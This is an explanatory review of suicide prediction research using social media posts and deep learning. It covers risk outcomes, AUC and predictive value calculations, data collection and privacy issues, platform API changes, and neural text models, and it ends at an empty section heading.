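# Deep learning and social media data in suicide prediction research since the early 2010s

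## Predicting suicide before social media, and how predictions are scored

Suicide prediction research aims to identify people at risk of suicide early enough to help them. More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Suicide*. For decades researchers looked for warning signs in demographic, psychological and medical information. Since about 2013 some have trained computer models on posts from Twitter, Reddit, Weibo, Facebook and Instagram. Many of these models use deep learning, a form of machine learning in which many-layered neural networks learn features directly from raw text or images.

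Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives* that social media and deep learning changed suicide prediction. After fifty years of research, they write, traditional statistical models still predicted suicide barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen at-risk case above a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Social media then gave researchers access to large amounts of personal material, and graphics processors let them train large neural networks on it. Reviews of these newer studies report AUCs between 0.61 and 0.95. Badian and colleagues urge caution about the high scores, first because almost none of the studies had a clinically valid measure of who was suicidal.

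The old and new ranges are comparable only if both measure the same thing. Often they do not, partly because researchers define "suicide risk" differently.

### Ideation, plan, attempt and death

Researchers use the phrase "suicide prediction" for predicting at least four outcomes. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, including a passive wish to be dead. A plan means the person has worked out how to act on those thoughts. An attempt is a suicidal act that the person survives. The fourth outcome is death by suicide.

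The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a standard questionnaire, separates the milder end of this range from the more severe, but does not cover deaths. It first asks about a wish to be dead and suicidal thoughts, and only people who answer yes go on to items about intent, planning and preparation. The cut-off greatly affects how many people count as at risk. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2020), 361 of the 1,002 Facebook users who were given the scale reported at least passive ideation, but only 132 met the stricter definition of high risk.

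Suicidal ideation is also much more common than suicide attempts in the general population. Chan, Wodchis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying differences between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone*, analysed survey answers from 14,708 people in Ontario. In the previous year, 2.1% had experienced ideation alone, and another 0.5% had also made a plan or an attempt. Interviewers asked these questions only of people who had reported a two-week period of low mood, so the true figures are probably higher. Chan and colleagues also cite a review in which the share of people with ideation who went on to attempt suicide ranged from 2.6% to 37%.

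The predictors also differ from step to step. Depression, hopelessness and impulsivity strongly predict who will develop suicidal thoughts, but only weakly predict who among those people will make an attempt, according to *What distinguishes adolescents with suicidal thoughts from those who have attempted suicide?*. Schafer, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide*, pooled long-term studies of the factors that leading theories of suicide emphasise and found that the associations weakened in a similar way. The pooled odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in people with and without a factor, was 2.87 for ideation, 1.43 for attempts and 1.08 for deaths, where 1 means no association.

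In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) treated ideation as a medical test for later suicide. They pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Only 41% of those who died had expressed ideation when assessed, and in studies that followed people over time, 1.7% of those with ideation died by suicide over an average of nine years. The AUC was 0.676. Results varied enormously between studies, so these averages are rough, but a model that recognised expressed ideation perfectly, but nothing else, could be expected to predict death about this well and no better. In surveys cited by Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) in *Suicide risk assessment*, 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

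The machine learning literature mixes all of these outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* (Bernert, Hilberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 87 studies published up to late 2018, with 28 on attempts, 14 on deaths, 9 on ideation and 18 on several outcomes. It classes the remaining 18 as "other", including 10 social media studies.

### Fifty years of risk factors

The AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58 come from *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 365 studies. The studies measured possible predictors and then followed people to see who later had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or died by suicide. They supplied 3,428 estimates of how well a factor predicted an outcome. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and on every statistical measure, and it had not improved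 between 1965 and 2014. No broad category of factor did much better than the rest. For attempts, the pooled odds ratio was 1.5 and no category had an AUC above 0.61, according to the introduction to *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*.

In a plain-language summary of the work, Franklin and Ribeiro attribute the poor results to researchers repeating similar studies. Nearly all the studies tested one factor at a time and followed people for about ten years on average. About 80% of the factors fell into five groups: internalising problems such as depression, externalising problems such as aggression, demographic traits, earlier self-injurious thoughts or behaviour, and stressful life events.

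The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that no single familiar factor identifies the people who will attempt suicide or die by it years later. It is much weaker evidence about how well the older methods could work with many factors together, because researchers had rarely tried that. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge the "very narrow methodological limits" of the research they pooled. Teismann and colleagues make the same criticism from a clinical perspective, since no therapist would judge a patient by one or two factors.

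Combining risk factors improves prediction but still misses many suicides. Teismann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, each of which used at least two variables to identify a high-risk group. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. Yet 44% of the patients who died by suicide had not been in the high-risk group. Many single factors predicted poorly even over short periods, according to the Military Suicide Research Consortium's *Short-Term Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*.

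Franklin and Ribeiro concluded that the field needed machine learning, which can weigh hundreds of factors at once. Schafer and colleagues later found that machine learning models had pooled odds ratios of 13.84 for ideation, 99.01 for attempts and 17.29 for deaths, far above those for theory-based factors. The comparison was uneven because the theory-based predictors were mostly single factors, while the models combined dozens. The machine learning studies also included cross-sectional ones, which classify people who are suicidal when the data are collected, while the theory-based studies were all longitudinal, predicting what happens later. This difference in study design probably does not explain the gap, because the longitudinal machine learning results were generally stronger than the cross-sectional ones.

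Machine learning models can reach high AUCs without social media data. In *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a systematic review, the average AUC was 0.807 across the 84 studies that reported one. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death* used Swedish national registers, and its models reached 0.88 for an attempt or death within 90 days of a psychiatric visit and 0.89 within 30 days. Not all models score this well. In *Identifying long-term and imminent suicide predictors*, models for a Norwegian population cohort scored between 0.38 and 0.57. A social media model with an AUC of 0.8 beats the average single risk factor but only roughly matches the average model built on records and surveys. The second comparison is fairer, and by that comparison much less of the improvement is due to social media data.

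### Training sets, test sets and thresholds

A machine learning model of this kind learns from a training set of examples with known answers, or labels, such as "at risk" and "not at risk". Researchers then score it on a test set of examples it has not seen, because a flexible model can memorise its training examples and score very well on them without learning anything that carries over to new people. Ophir and colleagues trained their models on 701 Facebook users, adjusted the settings on another 150 and tested on the remaining 151. They did this five times with different random divisions.

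For each person or post the model produces a number. To act on it, someone has to choose a threshold above which the model flags a case, and that choice fixes how many mistakes of each kind it makes. Four terms describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.
- The base rate is how common the outcome is in the population where the model is used.
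- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people or posts that are true cases.

The base rate of suicide depends on the length of the period as well as the population. Among patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, Teismann and colleagues put it at about 0.48% over a year and 0.06% over a week.

*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports results for a health-record model that predicts suicidal behaviour among people with multiple sclerosis. Of the 7,560 people in the results, 52 later showed suicidal behaviour, a base rate of 0.7%. The model's AUC was 0.77.

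| Specificity | Sensitivity | True cases flagged (of 52) | Non-cases flagged (of 7,508) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 12 | 375 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 37% | 19 | 751 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 63% | 33 | 1,502 | 2.1% |
| 48% | 90% | 47 | 3,914 | 1.2% |

All four rows describe the same model. Lowering the threshold catches more of the 52 but also flags thousands of other people, and at every setting at least 29 of every 30 flagged people were not true cases. Which row is best depends on what happens to a flagged person. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a commentary defending prediction models, makes this point against critics who judge a model by its sensitivity or positive predictive value at one threshold. A low threshold may be reasonable for a friendly check-in but indefensible for a hospital admission.

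### Working out an AUC by hand

The AUC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. Suppose a model scores seven people. The three who are at risk score 0.9 (A), 0.6 (B) and 0.4 (C), and the other four score 0.7 (W), 0.5 (X), 0.3 (Y) and 0.2 (Z). The calculation pairs each at-risk person with each of the others and checks whether the at-risk person has the higher score.

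| | W (0.7) | X (0.5) | Y (0.3) | Z (0.2) | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | correct | correct | correct | correct | 4 |
| B (0.6) | wrong | correct | correct | correct | 3 |
| C (0.4) | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | 2 |

Nine of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because the same number is the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases flagged against the share of non-cases flagged at every possible threshold. An AUC of 0.58 means that the at-risk person gets the higher score in 58 of every 100 pairs.

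Suppose the population contains a hundred people like W, a hundred like X, and so on, but the same three at-risk people. The base rate falls from 3 in 7 (43%) to 3 in 403 (0.7%). There are 1,200 pairs, 900 of them correct, so the AUC is still 0.75, because the added non-cases increase correct and incorrect pairs in the same proportion.

The AUC does not depend on how common cases are, so researchers can compare results from a sample in which one-third of users are at risk with results from one in which 1% are. A model also cannot get a high AUC by labeling everyone safe, which would give it high accuracy when cases are rare. Ophir and colleagues chose the AUC partly because it suits samples with far more non-cases than cases.

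But someone who has to respond to the flags will notice the difference at once. Set the threshold at 0.55. In the group of seven, the model flags A, B and W, and two of the three are at risk, a positive predictive value of 67%. In the group of 403 it flags A, B and a hundred people like W, and the positive predictive value drops to 2%. Sensitivity (two of three) and specificity (three of four) are the same in both groups. The general formula, with every term written as a fraction, is

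positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

When the base rate is very low, false positives far outnumber true positives, so the positive predictive value is low. Data from McHugh and colleagues show this effect. The odds ratio linking suicidal ideation to later suicide was similar in psychiatric and non-psychiatric settings (3.23 and 3.86), and specificity was higher in the non-psychiatric settings, yet the positive predictive value there was 0.3%, against 3.9% among psychiatric patients. Bernert and colleagues found that only 6 of 65 classification studies reported a positive predictive value, while 41 reported an AUC or enough information to calculate one.

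The AUC depends heavily on which non-cases a study includes, though not on how many. If W and X in the example were replaced by two people whose posts look nothing like those of anyone at risk, and the model scored both at 0.1, all twelve pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would be a perfect 1. The model would be the same, and it still could not tell B or C from someone like W.

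## How researchers obtained social media posts

Researchers have mostly collected posts in four ways: searching a platform for particular words, downloading whole forums, recruiting volunteers who share their accounts, and finding the accounts of people who had died by suicide. Who is included in a study, as a case or a non-case, depends on the method. Except in the volunteer studies, almost none of the people studied had agreed to take part.

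### The platforms researchers chose

Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 papers from 2013 to 2018 that used social media to predict people's mental health. Computer scientists publish mainly in conference proceedings, which standard indexes covered incompletely, and trial searches on engines such as Google Scholar returned over 200,000 results. The reviewers therefore picked 41 English-language conferences and journals by hand and searched them for 16 mental health terms combined with 8 social media terms. They found 4,420 papers, cut these to 2,344 by removing duplicates and ineligible kinds of publication, and then to 87 by reading titles and abstracts. After reading the 87 in full, they kept the 44 that made a quantitative prediction about individuals from social media data and concerned a mood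 or psychosocial disorder, its symptoms or its severity. They added 11 papers by following up references and 20 from a later search for work from 2018.

Thirty of the 75 papers used Twitter. Thirteen used Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and thirteen used Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. Six used Facebook and four used Instagram. The 75 papers cover mental health research in general, with 37 on depression and only 22 on suicidality. At least five of the 22 used Weibo and another five used Reddit, so Twitter was probably less dominant in suicide research than across all 75 papers.

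Twitter was popular with researchers largely because most tweets were public and its API (application programming interface), which let researchers' programs request data, was free. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, call the years from about 2010 a "golden age", when many platforms voluntarily offered APIs. Facebook was harder to study. It sharply restricted its API in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had used millions of people's Facebook data for political advertising without their consent. Facebook still offered researchers a tool called CrowdTangle, but it covered only the larger public pages and groups, so it was little help for studying ordinary people's posts.

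### Keyword searches

In a keyword study, researchers first list words and phrases they associate with suicide. Their program sends the list to the platform's API, which returns matching public posts with the time and account name. Twitter's API could search past tweets or stream new ones live. The researchers then discard duplicates and spam, label the remaining posts, and sometimes download more of each user's posting history. For comparison, they collect random tweets or search for neutral text such as "the" or "today is my birthday".

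Researchers studying mental health on Twitter usually collected data using keywords or phrases in which people disclosed a condition. In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, Di Cara and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 studies from 2013 to 2021, 50 of them on suicidality. Of the 119 data sets they could analyse, 80 were collected this way.

Several early studies of suicide and social media used posts from Twitter. O'Dea and colleagues collected tweets through the public API and trained simple classifiers on them, according to *Suicidal Ideation Detection*, a survey of the field by Ji, Pan and colleagues (2019). Burnap and colleagues (2015) worked with an expert on suicidality to sort tweets about suicide into six kinds, ranging from genuine disclosures to awareness campaigns. Coppersmith and colleagues (2016) searched for Twitter users who had publicly mentioned their own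 suicide attempt and given enough detail to date it. They compared these users' earlier tweets with those of users who seemed to be of similar age and gender.

As Burnap's six kinds suggest, a keyword list brings in anyone who uses the words, including campaigners and people discussing the news. In one set of 10,288 tweets that Ji and colleagues describe, only 594 expressed suicidal ideation. Keyword lists also miss suicidal people who write about something else, use slang the researchers did not anticipate, write in another language, keep their accounts private or post nothing at all. Coppersmith's method requires people to have survived an attempt and to be willing to tell strangers about it, so it excludes everyone who died. None of these studies required researchers to contact the people who wrote the tweets, so most of those people never learned that they were in a data set.

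### Whole forums

Reddit has a subreddit, r/SuicideWatch, for people who want to talk about suicide. Researchers could download everything in it without guessing which keywords to search for, either through Reddit's API or from Pushshift, an independent archive of the whole site. According to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), the archive held 651 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019, in monthly files that researchers could download or search.

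Early studies used online communities to find relevant users. In 2013 Masuda, Kurahashi and Onari studied mixi, a Japanese social network, and identified people with suicidal ideation by their membership of suicide-related communities. They compared these users with a control group on measures such as how many communities they belonged to and how many of their friends knew one another. De Choudhury and colleagues (2016) followed Reddit users who had posted in mental health forums and tried to predict which of them would later post in a suicide forum.

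Some people who post in suicide forums are not suicidal themselves. Zheng, Tao and Zhou (2025), in *RSD-15K*, had annotators read 14,613 posts from r/SuicideWatch, and 32% of the posts showed no suicide risk in the writer. Some of these writers were worried about a friend, and others denied any suicidal intent.

The same data set also shows a second kind of selection, towards frequent posters. It was drawn from 139,455 posts by 76,186 users, an average of fewer than two posts each. The 1,265 users whom Zheng and colleagues picked for labelling averaged between eleven and twelve. Frequent posters were a sensible choice for following risk over time, but the typical person in the forum posts once or twice and leaves, and a model trained on frequent posters learns little about such people.

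The forum method also misses people who read without posting and people who don't know about the forum. Reddit users go by pseudonyms, so researchers usually cannot tell how old a poster is or where they live. Pseudonyms give posters some protection but don't replace consent. People posted in r/SuicideWatch to get help from other users, and nobody asked them whether their posts could be used as training data.

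### Volunteers

Jashinsky and colleagues had shown that estimates of suicide risk from tweets correlated with actual suicide rates across US states. But a correlation between states cannot show that any particular person is suicidal. Braithwaite, Giraud-Carrier and colleagues set out to assess individuals in *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (2016).

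In one study, researchers advertised a ten-minute "Survey for Twitter users" on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and paid participants 30 to 50 cents. Participants had to be adults in the US with an active public account. They gave their Twitter username and filled in questionnaires, including a four-item screen for suicidal symptoms. The researchers then downloaded each participant's latest 200 tweets. The university's ethics board approved the procedure.

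The first round of recruitment began with 489 candidates. The researchers dropped 251 who had supplied no data and were mostly bots, 46 who failed attention checks, and 17 entries from people who had taken the survey more than once. Of the remaining 175, 101 had usable Twitter accounts. A second round of 111 candidates added 34 people. The final sample had 135 people, 17 of whom scored above the cut-off for suicidality.

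Seventeen people are very few to learn from, and the 135 were not typical of Americans, since they were better educated than average and all did paid tasks online. The activity rules may matter more. Braithwaite and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged fewer than two posts a month or had not tweeted in the past month. These rules are reasonable for analysing tweets, but they would exclude a person who goes silent as their mood worsens.

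Guan and colleagues (2015) took a similar approach on Weibo, combining questionnaire scores with people's profiles and language. So did Ophir and colleagues with 1,002 Facebook users, a sample large enough for neural networks. Across all mental health topics, 14 of the 75 papers that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed gave people screening questionnaires. Using questionnaires is slower and more expensive than a keyword search, but participants know that researchers are reading their posts, and they have reported for themselves whether they are suicidal.

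### People who had died

To study deaths, researchers search news reports for the names of people who died by suicide, look for matching accounts, and download their posts. Huang and colleagues did this in two of the 75 papers, published in 2014 and 2015, using Weibo posts and randomly chosen users for comparison. Di Cara and colleagues found that only 4 of the 119 data sets in Twitter studies came from news reports of deaths or from relatives who donated a dead person's posts.

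Of the collections described here, only these have death by suicide as the outcome, but they are small and unrepresentative. Journalists report a minority of suicides, and they are more likely to cover a death that is unusual or involves someone well known. The person must also have had a public account under a name that a stranger could recognise. People who have died cannot consent to the use of their posts. Donation by the family is probably the closest substitute, though relatives may not know what the person would have wanted.

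### Privacy

Many researchers have assumed that they need no permission to use public posts. An ethics board may agree, because a study of existing public posts can fall outside the definition of research on human participants. Users may disagree. Labeling someone as at risk of suicide also creates information that the person may not have made public, for example if they had only posted complaints about a bad week.

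Di Cara and colleagues checked whether 100 of the papers they reviewed, including all those from 2020 onwards, addressed ethics. Eighty-five did not, eleven discussed the issues thoroughly or had ethics approval, and four said ethics did not apply. Some papers quoted tweets word for word, sometimes next to the mental health label, or gave usernames. At least two research groups built web applications that displayed a prediction about a user's mental health based on their timeline or a tweet. Samaritans Radar, the best-known public tool of this sort, was a Twitter plug-in that monitored posts for signs of distress. It closed over privacy concerns.

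Deleted posts are a further difficulty, especially in forum archives. Someone who posts in a crisis may want the post gone a week later. The communication scholar Joseph Reagle explains in *On TheoryOfReddit* that Pushshift kept copies of posts after users deleted them, required people to opt out separately and was slow to act on requests. Some people used the archive specifically to find deleted messages.

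### The closures of 2023

Twitter, renamed X in 2023, ended free API access that year. Mimizuka and colleagues report that access then cost from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for one million. Academics had previously received a million tweets a month free, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), and the company threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the Twitter data they already had. Researchers studying the platform had to rely on old data sets.

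X changed its terms again in April 2026, replacing its flat-rate plans for smaller users with pay-per-use charges (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). European law may do more for researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give access to public data to researchers who belong to non-profit institutions and study systemic risks to the EU. Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed researchers about these access schemes and found that most of those who had applied had either heard nothing or been refused. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researcher access. Under X's action plan, the company has until mid-January 2027 to give eligible researchers free access and to stop forbidding them to copy public posts directly from the site, known as scraping (European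 Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*).

Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not help suicide researchers much. The act grants access for research on systemic risks, and it is unclear whether training a classifier on people's posts qualifies. A platform can also open its API while leaving out ordinary users. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, compared the Instagram posts that test accounts saw with what Meta's research library would return. The library's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. That rule affects people with few followers, who make up most of the people suicide researchers want to find.

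Reddit also introduced charges in 2023 and cut off Pushshift. The company said that fees would apply only to heavy users and that 98% of apps would keep free access (Fortune, 2023). Chancellor, who had co-written the 2020 review, called the fee harmful in the University of Minnesota's *Expert Alert* and argued that researchers and students should have free access. In practice, the obstacle became getting permission. Reddit now grants API access case by case, and one Cornell lab waited months for an answer until it found a personal contact at the company, according to Fast Company Middle East.

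Pushshift's service has ended, but volunteers still share copies of its data through a file-sharing site called Academic Torrents, and a successor, Arctic Shift, has kept collecting. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of health-related communities, used Arctic Shift for Reddit posts up to December 2025. Collection therefore continues partly outside Reddit's control, and the copies still pose the privacy problem over deleted posts. Researchers can also apply to an official trial program, Reddit for Researchers, which has dozens of participants, some of them working on health, according to OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* Baker and Kadiyala (2026) have released software that gathers posts through the official API as they appear.

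### Sharing and repeating old studies

Even when access was free, Twitter data sets were hard to share. Researchers commonly published only the ID numbers of their tweets, and other groups used the API to download the text again. This kept deleted tweets out of the shared data, but it also made the data sets shrink. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that the availability of tweets dropped significantly over time. Well before 2023, Ji and colleagues wrote that most Twitter data sets on suicidal ideation were no longer available because of the platform's policy.

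The new prices made it unrealistic to download any large collection again. The biggest data set in Di Cara's review, which Shen and colleagues built in 2017 to detect depression, has over 300 million tweets from people they judged to be depressed. Downloading those tweets again from their ID numbers would have cost $1.5 million at the 2023 rate of $5,000 per million, and would have taken 25 years at a million tweets a month. The 10 billion comparison tweets would have cost extra.

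Reddit data sets are easier to obtain. Zheng and colleagues compared nine suicide-risk data sets, including their own, and classed five as available to other researchers, all from Reddit. Their own data set reused posts from 2020 and 2021 with new labels. However, Reddit's terms, as quoted in *PETLP* (2025), allow academic use only if researchers do not redistribute the data or any models trained on it. The ban on sharing models makes it harder for a second team to do external validation, which means testing a finished model on different people, a different platform or a later period.

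The closures only partly explain why so few of these studies can be repeated. Di Cara and colleagues, who last searched for papers in December 2021, judged that 44 of their 164 papers gave enough detail for someone else to attempt a replication, and that another 52 would have required some guesswork. The other 68 lacked essential information that free access to every tweet would not have supplied, such as how the researchers had labelled the data or which algorithm they had used.

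## How neural networks and graphics processors changed the reading of posts

Researchers have to turn a post's words into numbers before a classifier can process them. In the early years of this research, most did this by counting words. From about 2017, more of them used neural networks, which learn from examples how to represent text as numbers. Neural networks usually score higher than word-counting methods on the same posts. The margin ranges from zero to about twenty percentage points, and the design of the network accounts for only part of it.

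### Counting words

Early studies commonly used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that uses a psychological dictionary to calculate the percentage of a text's words in categories such as first-person pronouns, anger and sadness. Other researchers counted individual words or short phrases. Among the 75 papers that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 38 used such word or character patterns, and 18 used general language measures such as the whole LIWC dictionary. The number of separate measurements, or features, ranged from 7 to more than 15,000.

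A toy dictionary might have three categories: first-person words (I, me, my), sadness words (cry, missed, tired) and social words (friend, talk, we). In the invented post "I missed the bus again and I am so tired," two of the ten words are first-person, two are sadness words and none is social, so the post becomes the numbers 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total to a probability. It learns the weights from labelled posts. With weights of 5, 6 and −4 and a constant of −3, the total would be (5 × 0.2) + (6 × 0.2) − (4 × 0) − 3 = −0.8, which gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.8) = 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would not flag the post. A support vector machine treats the same three numbers as the coordinates of a point. In training, it looks for the boundary that separates the at-risk posts from the others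 with the widest possible gap, and it then classifies each new post by the side it falls on.

Researchers who count individual words usually adjust the counts with a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to words that are rare in other posts. If "bus" makes up a tenth of the words in a post and occurs in 10 of 1,000 posts, its weight is 1/10 × ln(1,000 ÷ 10) = 0.46. If "the" also makes up a tenth of the post but occurs in 900 of the 1,000, its weight is 1/10 × ln(1,000 ÷ 900) = 0.01.

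In 2015, O'Dea and colleagues studied tweets using TF-IDF with a support vector machine. That same year, Burnap and colleagues fed about 300 features, including emotional terms and typical turns of phrase, to a rotation forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Long, Cabral and colleagues rebuilt both methods in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (2022) to compare them with neural networks.

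Models like these train quickly on an ordinary computer, and a clinician can look up which words raised a score. But they ignore word order, so "I missed the bus, not the party" and "I missed the party, not the bus" get identical counts. Counting pairs of words hardly helps, because only one pair in each sentence differs ("bus not" and "party not"). The toy dictionary also counts a missed bus as sadness. A model that has learned a weight for "tired" has none for "exhausted" unless that word also appeared in the training posts.

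### Why neural networks needed graphics processors

A neural network replaces the hand-made dictionary with layers of arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and applies a function to the sum, such as changing negative numbers to zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. During training, the program compares the network's answer with the label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the early layers compute features that researchers had not specified.

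Neural networks require a lot of arithmetic. A layer with 256 units and 300 inputs has a grid, or matrix, of 76,800 weights, and multiplying one list of 300 inputs by it takes 76,800 multiplications. If each word of a 50-word post supplies one such list, the layer needs 3.84 million multiplications for that post. Training repeats this for every layer and every post, usually several times, and the error calculations add at least as much arithmetic again.

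The 256 sums don't depend on each other, so a computer can do them all at once. A graphics processor (GPU) has hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply one operation to many numbers at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor has a handful of fast cores that work through varied tasks. Manufacturers designed GPUs to colour the pixels of video games, and from 2007 Nvidia's CUDA software made it much easier to use them for other calculations.

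The turning point came in 2012 at ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs from 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days using two gaming GPUs. Its first five guesses missed the correct name for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which relied on hand-designed features.

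Neural networks were decades old by then, but the result persuaded many researchers that a network could beat hand-designed features if it had enough labelled examples and computing power. Suicide researchers did not have a million labelled examples and had no prospect of getting them. They benefited from GPUs mostly indirectly, by adapting very large networks that companies and universities had trained on general text and released.

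Adapting an existing network takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Qi, Fu and colleagues adapted a language model to 1,249 Chinese posts in about an hour on one GPU (*Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets*, 2025). Feng, Martin and colleagues adapted a model with 72 billion weights on a single GPU (*Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, 2026). They stored those weights at low precision, kept them fixed, and trained only a small set of added ones.

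### From word embeddings to prompted models

Word embeddings gave networks a better starting point than word counts. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, learns to predict words from their neighbours in a large body of unlabelled text. It produces an embedding for each word, a list of perhaps 100 to 300 numbers. "Tired" and "exhausted" appear in similar surroundings, so their embeddings are similar, and what a classifier learns about one carries over to the other. Word2vec ran well on ordinary processors, so this improvement owed little to GPUs. The early suicide studies in the survey by Ji and colleagues include two from 2018, by Shing and colleagues and by Ji's own group, that added embeddings to word counts and other hand-made features.

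**Convolutional networks** represent a post as a grid of word embeddings, with one row per word. They slide small filters along the grid, each covering a few neighbouring words, and keep each filter's strongest response. These responses form a list whose length is the same for every post, and a final layer turns the list into a classification. In effect, the network learns which phrases are useful for classification, and close variants of a phrase trigger the same filter. The earliest example for suicidality in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review is a 2017 study that sorted Reddit posts by mental health condition. Shing and colleagues applied filters three, four and five words wide to all of a user's posts.

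**LSTMs**, or long short-term memory networks, process the words of a post in order. At each word, the network updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Learned "gates" set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. The output is the memory after the last word, or after every word. A word such as "not" can therefore change the effect of a word much later in the sentence. Bidirectional LSTMs also process the post from end to start. Coppersmith and colleagues and Sawhney and colleagues used LSTMs in 2018 studies of suicide risk. LSTMs run inefficiently on GPUs because each step has to wait for the one before.

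**Attention** lets a network give some words more influence than others. It calculates a weight for each word, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the numbers that represent the words. One troubling sentence can then dominate the result, even in a long post about an ordinary day. Coppersmith and colleagues combined attention with an LSTM in their 2018 model. *Latent Suicide Risk Detection on Microblog via Suicide-Oriented Word Embeddings* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used it twice, first to weight the words in a post and then to weight the posts in a person's recent history.

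In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which replaces the step-by-step memory with attention, comparing every word with every other word. GPUs can do these comparisons quickly as a few large matrix multiplications, which made it practical to train on billions of words.

**Contextual embeddings** followed in 2018. Word2vec gives "missed" the same numbers in "missed the bus" and "missed my friend". ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, passed the whole sentence through LSTMs and produced different numbers for each use of a word. BERT did this with a transformer, which Google trained to fill in words hidden from sentences. Researchers fine-tune BERT by adding a classification layer and continuing the training on their own labelled posts. The earlier training already captures grammar and word meaning, so a few thousand labelled posts can be enough.

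Of the suicide studies in Ji and colleagues' survey, the first to use BERT was Matero and colleagues' entry in a 2019 research competition on suicide risk in Reddit users. Ophir and colleagues also used contextual embeddings in their 2020 models of Facebook posts. In 2021, Shaoxiong Ji and others released MentalBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on Reddit posts about mental health, and tested it on several mental health tasks, including detecting suicide risk.

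**Prompted large language models** need no labelled training posts. The researcher writes instructions in ordinary language, adds the post, and gets text back. *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2023) was an early test. Its prompt defined four levels, from no evidence of risk to a high risk of an attempt in the near future, and told ChatGPT to reply with only a number from 0 to 3. A second version added eight labelled examples. At the setting that made its answers least random, ChatGPT declined to rate about 3% of users.

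### Slow adoption

Suicide researchers were slow to adopt neural networks. Of the 75 papers from 2013 to 2018 in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review, 24 used support vector machines, 15 used logistic regression and 14 used deep learning. Only three of the deep learning papers appeared in the first four years after the ImageNet result, and the other 11 appeared in 2017 or 2018.

Deep learning was rarer still in research on suicide. Of the 22 suicidality papers in the review, 20 are identified by reference number. Seven of those used support vector machines and seven used logistic regression, including one that used both. Only two used deep learning. A 2017 neural network by Benton and colleagues, which predicted suicide attempts alongside several diagnoses, could count as a third.

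Researchers probably kept using support vector machines partly because their data sets were small. Braithwaite and colleagues' Twitter sample, for example, included 17 suicidal people, and Long and colleagues found that neural networks did poorly on very small suicide data sets. Some researchers also preferred models that clinicians could interpret. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that 41 papers explained their choice of algorithm, and 30 of these had picked the one that scored best, so support vector machines were evidently still competitive.

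### Old and new models on the same posts

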